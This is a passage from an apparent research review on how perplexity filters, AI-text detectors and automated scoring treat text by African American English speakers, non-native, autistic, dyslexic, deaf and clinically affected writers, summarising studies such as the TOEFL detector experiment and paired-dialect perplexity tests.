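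Crowdworkers noticed the difference too when they compared continuations from GPT-2 with those from the detoxified versions, which went off topic more often when the prompt was in AAE. Xu and colleagues worry that AAE speakers would have to switch to mainstream English to get good service.

These measurements can also understate a bias. Welbl and colleagues prove a limit for filters that screen a model's output. If the filter accepts at least a share ε of the model's texts, and each text has n tokens, then the average loss per token can rise by no more than

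−ln(ε) / n

A filter that accepts half of all 100-token texts can raise the loss by at most 0.007, or less than 1 percent in perplexity. It could block every text about a particular group and the loss would barely change. A small gap in loss therefore doesn't rule out bias, though a large one is good evidence of it.

Strict filtering also brings diminishing returns. When the detoxified models in the DeepMind study produced text that Perspective scored above 0.75, human raters usually found it harmless. Of the strictly filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2 percent contained the word "gay". Filtering further on the same score would mostly have removed more harmless text.

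A developer can avoid much of this by choosing a higher cutoff. A cutoff of 0.2, which Welbl and colleagues used for their mildest filter, would remove a page that scored the same as "I am a deaf person". The 0.8 cutoff that Stranisci and Hardmeier used would keep that page, along with one that scored the same as "I am a person with mental illness" (0.62). Both cutoffs would remove a page that scored the same as "I saw his ass yesterday". Raising the cutoff seems to help more with mentions of disability than with dialect, at least on these few examples.

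Another option is to filter by website instead of by the words on the page. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a filter that blocks 4.6 million web domains and scores each page's address for suspect words. This filter would keep an AAE speaker's swearing on an ordinary blog, but it might block a sexual-health forum whose address contained a suspect word.

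## Non-native writers and AI-text detectors

AI-text detectors estimate whether a machine wrote a text, and schools, employers and publishers now base decisions on these estimates. Detectors have a different purpose from quality filters, but both score a text by its surface style, without information about its author. Researchers have run detectors on thousands of essays by people whose language background was known, which was not possible in the audits of web pages. Much of the evidence on how programs score second-language English therefore comes from detectors.

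### How detectors work

The simpler kind of detector calculates a text's perplexity, a measure of how hard the text is for a language model to predict, and flags the text as machine-written if its perplexity is below a cutoff. A chatbot writes by choosing probable words, so another language model can usually predict its text easily. Some detectors also measure "burstiness", which is how much features such as sentence length vary over a text.

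The trouble is that people can write predictably too. Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, explains the error with a ratio:

evidence of machine authorship = p(text | machine) / p(text | human)

A perplexity detector estimates roughly how likely a machine would be to write a text, but not how likely a person would be to write it. Suppose a stock phrase such as "there are advantages and disadvantages" is as common in human essays as in machine-written ones. The phrase is then no evidence either way, but it lowers the essay's perplexity, so it counts against the writer. Newer methods such as Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars partly correct for this by comparing a text's predictability with a baseline.

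The other main kind of detector is a classifier trained on examples of human and machine writing. Turnitin (2024), whose software checks student work at 16,000 institutions, describes one in a white paper. The classifier scores overlapping stretches of a few hundred words, combines these into a score for each sentence, and labels a document AI-generated if more than 20 percent of its sentences exceed a cutoff. Like the classifiers that select pretraining text, it can use any feature that differs between its two sets of examples. A detector trained on few examples by second-language writers might therefore misjudge their work.

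### The 2023 TOEFL experiment

Concern about non-native writers goes back mainly to a 2023 paper by Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They tested seven widely used detectors on 91 TOEFL essays from a Chinese education forum, all from 2020 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed. For comparison, they also tested the detectors on 88 essays by US eighth-graders.

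On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.2 percent of the TOEFL essays and 5.2 percent of the American ones. All seven detectors flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. The 18 essays had significantly lower perplexity than the other TOEFL essays.

The two groups of writers differed in age as well as first language. They also answered different questions, and the TOEFL essays were very short. Two further experiments avoid these differences by comparing each essay with a rewritten version of itself.

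Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The detectors' average error rate fell from 61.2 to 11.8 percent, and perplexity rose. When they asked it to simplify the word choices in the American essays, as if a non-native speaker had written them, the error rate rose from 5.2 to 56.7 percent, and perplexity fell. Each essay kept its question and author, so neither can explain these changes.

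The results are harder to interpret because ChatGPT did the editing, which made the rewritten essays partly machine-written. Emi (2025), in *How accurate is Pangram AI Detection on ESL?*, a post for the detector company Pangram, objects that Liang and colleagues still counted these essays as human. Some of the extra flags on the American essays may therefore have been correct. But this can't explain the TOEFL result, where the detectors flagged fewer essays after ChatGPT edited them. ChatGPT may also have changed grammar or sentence structure, although the instructions mentioned only word choice.

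Liang and colleagues found a weaker version of the same pattern in 1,574 accepted papers from a machine learning conference whose submission deadline fell two months before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity, even after adjusting for the papers' review ratings. The p-values were about 0.03, and country is only a rough guide to an author's first language.

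Within months, the education charity Quill withdrew its checker, one of the seven, according to The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023). Quill said generative AI had become too sophisticated to detect.

### Longer essays and larger samples

Turnitin replied in 2023 that the TOEFL essays were all under 150 words, too short to judge reliably. Its own detector, which was not among the seven, doesn't accept texts of fewer than 300 words. The company tested it on public collections of essays by native speakers and learners. For essays of at least 300 words, the error rate was nearly the same for both groups. For essays of 150 to 300 words, the gap was larger and the error rate was well above the company's target of 1 percent.

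In the 2024 white paper's results for longer texts, Turnitin's original detector wrongly flagged 1.35 percent of learners' essays and 1.30 percent of native speakers'. A newer version wrongly flagged 0.86 and 0.87 percent, respectively. These are good results, but they come from a company's test of its own product, and they don't show that length caused the gap Liang and colleagues found. Turnitin had also deliberately included second-language writers in its training data, which may have helped just as much.

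A much larger study suggests that length is not the whole explanation. Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, ran 16 detectors on 41,743 essays by US students in grades 6 to 12, of whom 10,664 were English learners. With length, perplexity and students' other characteristics held constant, ten detectors were significantly more likely to flag learners' essays, and two were significantly less likely to. Since perplexity was held constant, the predictability of the text probably doesn't fully explain the gap either.

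Most of the differences were small. In the raw averages, only three detectors had gaps above 0.05, ranging from 0.14 to 0.18. These three were also inaccurate. Given one human-written essay and one machine-written essay, two of them would have chosen the wrong one as machine-written more than half the time, and the third would have been right 67 percent of the time. Desklib, the most accurate detector in the test, was right 99 percent of the time and had a gap of only 0.001.

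Stowe and colleagues also found that seven detectors flagged non-White learners' essays significantly more often than other essays, while only one did so for White learners' essays. Part of this contrast may come from sample size, because a bias is harder to detect in a smaller group, and there were 9,443 essays by non-White learners but only 1,221 by White learners.

A detector's test results can also depend on its cutoff. In *BAID*, Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025) tested Desklib at its default cutoff on essays from one of the same collections, whereas Stowe and colleagues chose a cutoff using similar student essays. Basu, Zhang and Raheja reported a recall of 0.77 for English learners and 0.85 for other students. They treat recall as the ability to recognize human writing, so Desklib apparently flagged 23 percent of learners' essays and 15 percent of the others as AI-written. The other three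 detectors in *BAID* also had lower recall for learners, by 0.02 to 0.06.

### Commercial detectors in 2025 and 2026

The newest commercial detectors make far fewer mistakes. Emi reports that Pangram wrongly flagged about eight of 25,021 texts by learners (0.032 percent) and none of the 91 TOEFL essays. GPTZero, one of the original seven, reports that it wrongly flagged 1.1 percent of those essays and labelled another 6.6 percent possible AI. The essays have been public since 2023, so a company could improve its score by training on them. Emi says Pangram did not train on them.

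Emi attributes Pangram's results partly to training on non-native and informal English. A study at ETS, the company behind the GRE graduate admissions test, is consistent with this explanation. Jiang, a researcher there, says the study's detectors recognized ChatGPT's essays with nearly perfect accuracy. According to Emi, the detectors showed no bias against non-native writers when the training data included enough of their writing, though the setting was much simpler than real use.

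Independent tests confirm that some commercial detectors rarely flag human writing, but they provide less evidence about non-native writers. In 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors on human and machine-written passages. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reports that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 19. The passages came from blogs, fiction and science, and the reported results don't separate native from non-native authors. Free tools can be much less accurate. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) reports that open-source detectors misclassified up to 78 percent of human text.

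### Why a quality filter may do the opposite

The TOEFL essays that all seven detectors flagged as AI-written were unusually predictable. Many perplexity filters are designed to keep predictable text, so the same trait could help these essays get into a training corpus. The TOEFL results are often cited as evidence that automatic scores penalize nonstandard English, but that may not hold for these filters.

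| Feature of the writing | Effect on perplexity | Perplexity detector | Filter that keeps predictable text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common words and set phrases | Lowers it | More likely to flag | More likely to keep |
| Unexpected errors or dialect grammar | Raises it | Less likely to flag | More likely to remove |

Learner English often combines a limited vocabulary, which makes it more predictable, with grammatical mistakes, which make it less so, and the overall effect is hard to guess. Smirnov separated the two by correcting the grammar of non-native essays while changing little else. The detector's estimate that a machine had written them rose by 0.15 to 0.21, about three times as much as for writing that was already fluent. The errors had therefore made the essays less likely to be flagged, but under a filter that favours predictable text, they would presumably make the essays more likely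 to be excluded.

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compared 135,389 documents by non-native writers, including research papers and application essays, with versions corrected by native-speaking editors. One of the researchers works for the company that did the editing. The four detectors that rely most directly on word probabilities tended to give slightly higher AI scores after editing. The rise was statistically significant for two of them over all the documents, and for all four in the documents from before ChatGPT. The opposite happened when ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays. Editors mostly fix grammar and unclear phrasing, which tends to make a text more predictable, while rarer words make it less so.

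The same edits had opposite effects on other detectors. In the documents from before ChatGPT, editing raised the error rate of Fast-DetectGPT by 5 or 6 percentage points and cut that of MAGE, a trained classifier, by 9 to 13. Park and colleagues had no comparison group of native-written documents, so they can't say whether the detectors are biased against non-native writers. The pairs do show that better English can help or hurt the same author, depending on the detector.

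Perplexity also depends on the model used to measure it. Liang and colleagues used GPT-2, which was trained on a wide range of web pages, while CCNet used a small model trained on Wikipedia. An essay full of "I think" may have low perplexity under GPT-2 but higher perplexity under a model trained only on an encyclopedia. English web pages from Asia scored slightly worse on a Wikipedia perplexity filter, though learner English may not be the reason.

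For African American English (AAE), the formula for perplexity suggests that a detector would be less likely to flag the text and a filter more likely to remove it. Some results fit this prediction. Smirnov found almost no false alarms on AAE interviews when the detector's cutoff was set to catch 90 percent of familiar kinds of machine text, and found that false alarms fell mainly on formal native prose. Stowe and colleagues found that most detectors flagged Black students' essays less often than average, though nobody had labelled those essays by dialect. But all four detectors in *BAID* had lower recall on AAE tweets than on mainstream ones. The tweets were short and came from different collections, so dialect may not be the cause. For autistic writers, even the direction of any effect is unknown, since *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) cites only anecdotes.

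Trained classifiers make the direction of the bias even harder to predict. *Who Writes What* (2025) suggests that they could flag weaker learners for their errors and advanced learners for their polish. In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, Kirichenko (2026) had language models write Russian texts on the same tasks under different instructions, then scored the texts with four measures of how machine-like they seemed. Changing the instructions lowered three of the scores and raised the fourth, which came from a language model acting as a judge. A bias found with one tool can therefore be reversed in another, even when both are supposed to measure the same thing.

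### If a detector becomes a filter

As machine-written pages spread, developers have a reason to add detectors to their pretraining pipelines. Human writing that a detector mistook for machine text would then be removed from the training data, so the filter would have the same bias as the detector. The published recipes for FineWeb and DCLM don't include this step, so the TOEFL result is not evidence about what those two corpora lost.

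How much a group would lose depends heavily on the detector. The table converts published error rates into the retention ratios that would follow if a developer removed every flagged text:

| Detector | Learners' texts flagged | Native or other students' texts flagged | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven, Liang and colleagues | 61.2% | 5.2% | 0.41 |
| Desklib, Basu and colleagues | 23% | 15% | 0.91 |
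| Turnitin, newer version, company test | 0.86% | 0.87% | 1.00 |
| Pangram, company test | 0.02% | 0.00% | 1.00 |

The last two rows come from essays of ordinary length, but many texts on the web are shorter. Chicago Booth reports that all three commercial detectors in the University of Chicago study became less accurate on passages under 50 words. Formatting could also cause errors. When Kirichenko removed the emphasis markers from one text, the software separated headings from prose differently, and its result changed from a confident "machine" to "human". Pretraining pipelines strip formatting from every page before scoring it.

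A developer would also want to catch text from models that the detector had never seen. To catch 90 percent of such text, one of Smirnov's detectors had to flag 69 percent of formal human essays from an unfamiliar source. A filter this strict would remove much polished native prose, and might spare some learners because of their mistakes. If the pipeline also had a perplexity filter that kept only predictable text, careful writers with a small vocabulary could pass that filter but fail the detector, which tends to flag predictable text.

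### Automated grading

Automated essay scoring is closer to quality filtering than AI detection is, because scoring and filtering are both meant to reward good text. ETS's *AI-assisted writing implications for automated scoring* explains that scoring systems often rely on grammar, usage, mechanics, style and organisation. A learner who makes many grammatical errors is therefore likely to get a lower mark. That can be fair in a test of English, but grammatical errors would be a poor reason to leave a clear explanation of photosynthesis out of a training corpus.

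To show that a scoring system is biased against non-native writers, researchers need to compare its marks with those of trained human examiners on the same essays and find that it marks these writers down by more than the examiners do. A lower average mark isn't enough. ETS compared its e-rater system with human raters, but it studied differences between human and AI-generated essays, so its study doesn't answer this question.

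The same caution applies to the language models that now rate web pages for educational value. The old GPT-3 filter's scores barely tracked TOEFL examiners' grades, but the scores of a language model that follows written instructions about grammar could track them much more closely. The edited manuscripts that Park and colleagues used would make a good test. If a model gave the corrected version of a paper a higher educational score than the original, the difference would come from the English, because both versions have the same author and subject.

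## Neurodivergent and disabled writers

No published study seems to have run a pretraining quality filter on text by autistic, dyslexic, Deaf or otherwise disabled writers and counted what it removed. Lucy and colleagues came closest when they sorted websites by how their owners described themselves, but they reported no results by disability. The evidence on these writers is therefore indirect and consists of one experiment with an AI-text detector, several clinical studies of speech, some research on spelling, and personal accounts. None of the measurements covers ADHD.

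Part of the difficulty is ethical. A researcher could train a program to recognize autistic writers and audit filters with its labels, much as Deas and colleagues did for African American English (AAE), but the program could also expose people who have not disclosed a diagnosis. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, by Summer Chambers and Matthew Kelley, describes two studies that trained models to predict from tweets whether the author was autistic. One team later acknowledged that the people who wrote the tweets had not explicitly consented, and deleted its models and data. Chambers and Kelley have not released their own collection of posts because they fear similar misuse.

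### A detector on autism forums

Chambers and Kelley tested the claim, previously based on anecdotes, that AI-text detectors flag autistic writers more often than others. They collected posts from 13 Reddit forums for autistic people. For comparison, they chose 12 general forums with posts in a similar style, mostly long first-person stories about mental health, social situations or embarrassing moments.

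The researchers kept one post per author and dropped posts under 1,000 characters. From the general group, they removed posts that mentioned autism and posts by anyone who also appeared in the autism group. Relatives of autistic people had written some of the older posts in the autism forums, so the researchers also removed posts with phrases such as "my daughter" next to words about autism.

OpenAI released the detector in 2019 to recognize text from GPT-2. It flagged shorter posts more often, and the posts from the autism forums were shorter on average. Chambers and Kelley therefore ran a second test in which they cut every post to 300 words.

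| | Posts at original length | Posts cut to 300 words |
|---|---|---|
| Number of posts | 59,947 | 33,216 |
| Flagged, autism forums | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| Flagged, general forums | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Odds ratio, adjusted | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.09 to 1.42 | 1.24 to 1.81 |

(The confidence intervals follow from the published standard errors. The detector reads only about the first 480 tokens of a longer post.)

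An odds ratio of 1.25 means that a post from an autism forum had 25 percent higher odds of being flagged, with the other measured features held constant. Neither result is likely to be due to chance, but the absolute difference is four or five posts in every thousand. A gap of that size may badly harm a student who is falsely accused, but it would hardly change a corpus. If a developer removed every post that this detector flagged, the retention ratio for the autism forums would be about 0.995.

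Overly predictable writing does not explain these errors, though it is the usual explanation and applied to the TOEFL essays that all seven detectors flagged. Average perplexity and burstiness (the variation in sentence length) were about equal in the two groups. Both were very slightly higher in the autism forums, which should have lowered the detector's scores for those posts. The gap also remained when the regression held perplexity, burstiness, word length and sentence length constant. The study does not identify what else in the posts raised the scores.

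Differences in topic are an obvious possible explanation. Chambers and Kelley removed every general post that mentioned autism, which separated the two groups of authors more cleanly but also guaranteed that they wrote about different things. A detector trained on examples can use any word to tell the groups apart, including words about diagnosis and sensory overload. A better comparison would use posts by both groups in the same forum on a subject such as cooking.

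Forum membership is also a rough proxy for autism, since some people in the autism forums are not autistic and some in the general forums are. Chambers and Kelley argue that this mixing hides part of the difference, so the true gap may be larger, but the correction would probably be small. If non-autistic people wrote a fifth of the posts in the autism forums, and the detector flagged those posts at the general rate of 1.5 percent, the rate for autistic authors would be 2.0 percent instead of 1.9. The argument also assumes that autism caused the gap. If topic caused it, identifying autistic authors more accurately would not widen it.

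The third weakness is that the study relies on one old detector. Chambers and Kelley briefly tried another free tool, but its scores matched OpenAI's to two decimal places, so it was probably the same model on a different website. Newer detectors differ in which writers they penalize. Some posts also date from after ChatGPT's release, and a few may really be machine-written. The researchers adjusted for whether a post came from before or after 2020 but did not restrict the test to older posts.

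For quality filters, the perplexity result is more useful than the flags. If posts by the two groups are equally predictable on average, there is no obvious reason a perplexity filter would favor one group, at least when its scoring model resembles the one Chambers and Kelley used. This result is the nearest thing to a measurement of a filter on autistic writing, and it shows no sign of a penalty. It doesn't apply to classifier-based filters, whose scores depend on topic and vocabulary.

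### Formulaic or idiosyncratic style

Descriptions of autistic language conflict. According to Chambers and Kelley, diagnostic guides list "formal", "rigid", "repetitive" or "pedantic" language among the features clinicians should look for. Other research describes invented words and unusual phrasing. Formulaic writing should have lower perplexity than idiosyncratic writing, and Chambers and Kelley suggest that idiosyncratic language may explain why posts in the autism forums were no more predictable than the rest. Most of the research they cite concerns speech, often children's, and little of it describes how autistic adults write.

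Both descriptions could be accurate for different people, or for one person on different subjects, and the average would then hide a wider spread. Suppose autistic writers' perplexity scores had the same average as everyone else's but were 20 percent more spread out (an invented figure). A filter that kept the middle half of the comparison group's pages would keep 43 percent of the autistic writers' pages, and one that kept only the comparison group's most predictable tenth would keep 14 percent of the autistic writers' pages.

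Researchers also disagree about whether these features are faults. Many have classified them as deficits in pragmatics, the use of language in social situations. Others, with support from autistic self-advocates, call them differences. Chambers and Kelley cite evidence that autistic people without a language impairment communicate with each other as effectively as non-autistic people do among themselves, which supports the second view.

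The dispute matters for filters that use a language model's ratings, because some of them instruct the model to reward clear or coherent writing. If an autistic writer's explanation is clear to autistic readers but unexpected in form to others, a model that rates by the majority's expectations may give it a low mark. That mark would be roughly right on the deficit view, whereas on the difference view it would be a mistake and the corpus would lose a good explanation. The forum study did not involve ratings of quality, but an experiment could measure how often such models and autistic readers disagree.

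### Accounts of false accusations

Some neurodivergent writers have described what happened when a detector or a reader mistook their work for AI writing. In the best-documented case, Adelphi University in New York State accused Orion Newby, a first-year student, of using AI to write a history paper. Newsday reports that the essay was deemed "too advanced" for a first-year student, and that Newby attributed its style to his learning and neurological disabilities and the tutoring he receives for them. A local report, *Autistic Adelphi University Student Accused By Professor of Using AI to Cheat*, describes him as on the autism spectrum. Turnitin's detector had given the paper an AI score of 100 percent, according to *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, guidance for universities from the law firm Steptoe.

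Newby sued and won. Newsday reports that the judge called the university's finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered the university to clear his record. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* describes the outcome as a finding that he did not use AI, but the judge's quoted words concern only the grounds for the university's decision. In neither account did the judge rule that the detector is biased against autistic students. The tutoring also makes the cause harder to isolate, because tutors may teach a polished style to students with or without disabilities.

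Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work* describes several students who faced false accusations, including Olmsted, who is neurodivergent. It reports that students, academics and AI developers believe people who write in a generic or mechanical way are most at risk of this. Chambers and Kelley mention a professor who thought autism was the reason someone mistook their emails for AI output. They also cite Gegg-Harrison and Quarterman, two academics who ran several detectors on their own writing and got far more false positives than the makers advertise. The two think their neurodivergence may be a cause, and other neurodivergent people wrote to them with similar fears.

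In ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*, a lawyer named Altman says that many autistic students are being targeted because they have learned to write straightforwardly. A lawyer hears mainly from people in trouble, so his impression doesn't show how common this is.

Such stories can reveal little about rates. If 3 percent of writers are autistic, and a detector wrongly flags 1.7 percent of them and 1.2 percent of other writers, the figures from the 300-word test, then about 4 percent of the people wrongly flagged would be autistic. Nobody could notice the difference between 3 and 4 percent from news reports, and even an unbiased detector would wrongly flag many autistic people.

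Several of the writers blame a formulaic style, an explanation the Reddit study did not test. Posts in the autism forums were not unusually predictable, but people write differently in forums than in essays, and schools teach formulas for essays. Comparing school essays by students with and without a diagnosis, on the same assignments, would test the writers' explanation directly.

### Predictability in clinical studies of speech

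Psychiatrists and speech researchers use language models to measure how unpredictable patients' speech is, mostly hoping to diagnose illness earlier or more cheaply. Their usual measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal, so these studies measure almost the same thing as a perplexity filter.

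The clearest increase comes from aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke. *Clinical efficacy of pre-trained large language models through the lens of aphasia* (Cong, LaCroix and Lee, 2024) studied 441 people with aphasia and 341 without it. Each participant looked through a wordless picture book of Cinderella and retold the story. A participant without aphasia said "and they get married and live happily ever after", which had an average surprisal of 3.04 under GPT-2. A patient's "very nice, little girl and her bag and" scored 6.86. If these are natural logarithms, the patient's words have about 45 times the perplexity. The example exaggerates the typical gap, since "happily ever after" is a stock phrase.

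Cong and colleagues then compared types of aphasia, using 186 patients and 76 controls. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and leave out grammatical words, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but often choose the wrong words. For all five language models, average surprisal was highest for the Broca's group, lower for the Wernicke's group and lowest for the controls. The groups' scores overlapped to a degree that varied by model. A program that used all five models' scores distinguished samples from people with and without aphasia with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 71 percent using GPT-2's scores alone.

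*Evaluating the utility of large language models* (Cong, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same group, gives "is", "the" and "at" as examples of words that people with Broca's aphasia leave out. AAE speakers and some learners of English leave out some of the same words for unrelated reasons, with a similar effect on perplexity.

In the 2024 study, the speech of people who used shorter utterances had much higher surprisal. The first words of any utterance are hard to predict because the model has little context for them, so some of the gap may come from brevity rather than unusual wording. A filter that scores a whole page would give later sentences more context than this method did.

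Schizophrenia also seems to make speech less predictable in some tasks. For *Tracking the dynamic breakdown of contextual coherence in schizophrenia using language models*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) recorded 249 patients and 159 controls, all speaking Korean, in eight tasks of about a minute each. They scored up to the first 100 tokens of each recording with two Korean models and adjusted for age, sex, education and amount of speech. With each model, patients had significantly higher average surprisal in five of the eight tasks. The difference was typically largest between the 50th and 70th tokens, once a speaker had to keep a longer stretch of talk coherent.

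The gap was clearest when people talked freely about their week or daily routine. When they described photographs, only one of six comparisons was statistically significant. Ryu and colleagues think a picture gives the speaker an external structure to follow.

That may help explain a null result from Turkey. In *Three dimensions of speech coherence in people with early psychosis*, Çokal, Aloraini and colleagues (2025) compared picture descriptions from 53 people who had had a first episode of psychosis, 64 at very high risk of one, 39 with a family history and 34 controls. Perplexity did not differ between the groups. The first-episode patients made more unclear references, such as a "he" that could mean either of two men. Across the sample, more unclear references went with higher perplexity, but the correlation was too weak for perplexity to separate the groups.

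Çokal and colleagues offer a different explanation. An earlier English study that found higher perplexity tested mostly unmedicated patients with more severe symptoms, whereas the Turkish patients were clinically stable. With only 34 controls, the Turkish study could also have missed a modest difference.

The speech of people with Alzheimer's disease can have lower or higher perplexity than that of controls, depending on whether the calculation adjusts for vocabulary range. *The structure of spontaneous speech changes in Alzheimer's disease* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared picture descriptions by 148 English-speaking patients and 143 controls. The patients' speech had lower perplexity, but they used a narrower range of words, which makes speech easier to predict. Once the researchers adjusted for this, the patients' perplexity was significantly higher (z = 2.76). The difference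 also reversed in a smaller Greek sample of 26 patients and 28 controls, but the adjusted difference was close to zero.

A pretraining filter that prefers predictable text would slightly favour the patients' speech, unless a rule against repetition removed it first. The adjusted result in the abstract, an increase in perplexity, points the other way, but a filter makes no such adjustment, so the raw figure is the relevant one.

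All four studies are weak evidence about writing on the web because bloggers, unlike speakers, can reread a draft, run a spellchecker or ask a friend for help. The speech samples are also short responses to a researcher's prompt. The English samples in the Alzheimer's study averaged about 50 words by the researchers' count, close to the minimum that the Gopher rules require of a web page.

The speakers probably differ from the disabled people who publish online. Clinical studies recruit people because of a diagnosis, and some participants have severe impairments. In the aphasia study, people with milder symptoms had lower surprisal, and they are presumably more likely to keep a website. Transcripts also miss effects of disability that appear mainly in writing, because the transcriber, whether a person or software, supplies the spelling and punctuation.

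The scoring models also differ. The clinical researchers used general-purpose models trained on large collections of text, while CCNet uses a small model trained on Wikipedia. Findings about aphasia or psychosis also don't transfer to autism or dyslexia. But the studies do show that disabilities can make language more or less predictable, which is reason enough to test each group separately.

### Spelling, signing and communication aids

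*A Computer-Based Method to Improve the Spelling of Children with Dyslexia* (2015) describes a spelling game built from 2,654 English and 1,171 Spanish errors made by children with dyslexia. It reports that such errors differ from ordinary misspellings. Some involve wrong word endings, as in "warnment" for "warning". People with dyslexia tend not to notice errors consciously as they read, so rereading a draft may help them less than it helps other writers.

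For a rough estimate, suppose that a misspelling makes a word 1,000 times less probable and doesn't affect the probability of the words around it. One misspelling in every 100 words would then raise a page's perplexity by about 7 percent, and one in every ten would double it. In a perplexity filter, a page with occasional misspellings would keep nearly the same rank, but an unedited page by someone with severe dyslexia could rank much lower.

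The kind of error also affects whether a text passes a filter. A spellchecker will catch "warnment" because it is not a word, but a simple one will miss "form" typed in place of "from". That mistake would also barely change the score from a classifier that counts single words, but it would affect the score from a perplexity filter, because "form" is improbable in that position. A text corrected only where a spellchecker underlines errors could therefore pass the classifier but not the perplexity filter.

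Human readers also find some errors harder than others. *Character-based Surprisal as a Model of Reading Difficulty in the Presence of Error* (Hahn, Keller and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes misspellings by writers who are unsure of a word from typing slips, such as two swapped letters. A language model that predicts text letter by letter predicted how long people took to read texts with errors, including how the type and number of errors affected reading time. Such a model can give partial credit to a misspelling that shares most of its letters with the right word. Models that work with whole words or multi-letter pieces may penalize the same misspelling more heavily. The errors in the experiment did not come from dyslexic writers, so the size of the effect for their errors remains unknown.

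Many deaf people grow up with English and write it as hearing people do. Others have a sign language with its own grammar as their first language, so their writing is most like that of people using English as a second language. American Sign Language does not mark tense with verb endings, so a writer who grew up with it may leave the "-ed" off an English verb. As with other learner English, such omissions would raise perplexity, while a small vocabulary would lower it.

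Communication aids, which people with severe speech or movement impairments use to compose messages, could also either help or hurt a text's chances of passing the filters. Many aids suggest the next word or store whole phrases. Text assembled from likely suggestions should be easy for a language model to predict, so a perplexity filter might rate it well. But each word can take several seconds to select, which gives users a strong reason to be brief. The Gopher minimum of 50 words would remove a 40-word post written with an eye-tracking device before a perplexity filter or a classifier scored it.

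## The same meaning in two dialects: experiments on prediction and reward

The audits of web pages and forum posts couldn't fully separate style from topic, but a paired experiment can. A researcher rewrites a text in another dialect, keeping its meaning, and gives both versions to the same model. If the model scores "she be working late" below "she usually works late", the difference can't be due to topic.

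Researchers have used pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in African American English (AAE) and one in mainstream American English, to test how well language models predict each version and how highly reward models rate it.

### Where the pairs come from

A paired experiment depends on the quality of its translations. The cheapest way to translate is with a program that applies grammar rules. VALUE, a program by Ziems and colleagues, has ten rules for turning mainstream English into AAE, such as leaving out "is". Three AAE speakers checked the rules and found each at least 91.4 percent accurate. Researchers can also apply one rule at a time to see which feature causes a problem, as *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) does for Singaporean English.

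But a program can follow correct rules and still produce text that nobody would write. PhonATe, which respells words to match AAE pronunciation, scored 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. Programs also fail on some sentences. *DiaLLM* (2026) describes converting one set of rated answers into several varieties of English, which yielded about 18,400 usable pairs for Indian English and 11,800 for Australian English.

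People can produce more natural pairs, especially when they start from real AAE. Groenwold and colleagues collected 2,019 tweets in AAE and had crowdworkers rewrite them in mainstream English. For ReDial, a set of about 1,200 reasoning problems, AAE speakers rewrote mainstream English problems in their dialect. These versions use the speakers' own grammar, but few people would choose to write logic puzzles in AAE.

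Language models can now do the rewriting too. For *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), Google's Gemini translated 17,479 AAE tweets into mainstream English, and three native speakers checked 2,000 of the results. This keeps the AAE authentic but pairs human writing with machine writing.

### How well models predict each version

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave both versions of the ReDial problems to nine base models, which have been through pretraining only. All nine predicted the AAE version less well. Their loss on it was higher by an average of 0.56 nats per token (nats are the unit of loss calculated with natural logarithms), with a range of 0.47 to 0.66 across models. Perplexity was 60 to 93 percent higher.

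Yang also compared dialects to random typing errors in three sets of pairs. The table gives the perplexity of the changed text divided by that of the mainstream original, as a median over a larger group of models.

| Change to the mainstream text | Tweets, rewritten by people | Conversational questions, converted by rules | Reasoning problems, rewritten by AAE speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | 2.89 | 3.13 | 1.65 |
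| 5% of characters replaced | 2.33 | 3.08 | 1.36 |
| 5% of characters deleted | 3.06 | 3.52 | 1.43 |
| 15% of characters deleted | 9.64 | 12.53 | 2.06 |
| Singaporean English | | 4.92 | |
| Indian English | | 3.99 | |
| Appalachian English | | 2.10 | |
| Chicano English | | 1.46 | |

AAE was about as hard for these models to predict as mainstream English with one character in twenty wrong. A perplexity filter that keeps the most predictable text would therefore rank the AAE version of a page lower than the mainstream English version, though the ratios could be quite different if the filter's scoring model was trained only on Wikipedia.

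One possible cause is tokenisation, the step that cuts text into tokens. A tokeniser may keep "building" whole but cut "buildin'" into three pieces. Across the tokenisers that Yang tested, AAE tweets needed on average 0.07 more tokens per word than their mainstream versions. That difference is small, and tokenisation probably isn't the main cause, because the Indian and Singaporean texts needed fewer tokens than the mainstream originals but had the highest perplexity of the five dialects.

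Yang then gave nine chatbots the reasoning problems one character at a time, so that text in both dialects was split the same way. The gap in accuracy between the dialects widened for five models and narrowed for four. So the way a finished model splits text doesn't explain its lower accuracy on AAE. But the models had been trained on text split in the usual way, so the experiment can't show whether a different tokeniser during pretraining would have helped. Another control would be to keep only pairs with equal token counts, as Nayeem and Rafiei did for British and American spelling.

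### The gradient comparison

Yang compared what a model would learn from each version. When a model trains on a text, it slightly adjusts all its internal numbers, and the gradient is the list that determines those adjustments. Yang measured how similar two gradients were on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they have nothing in common.

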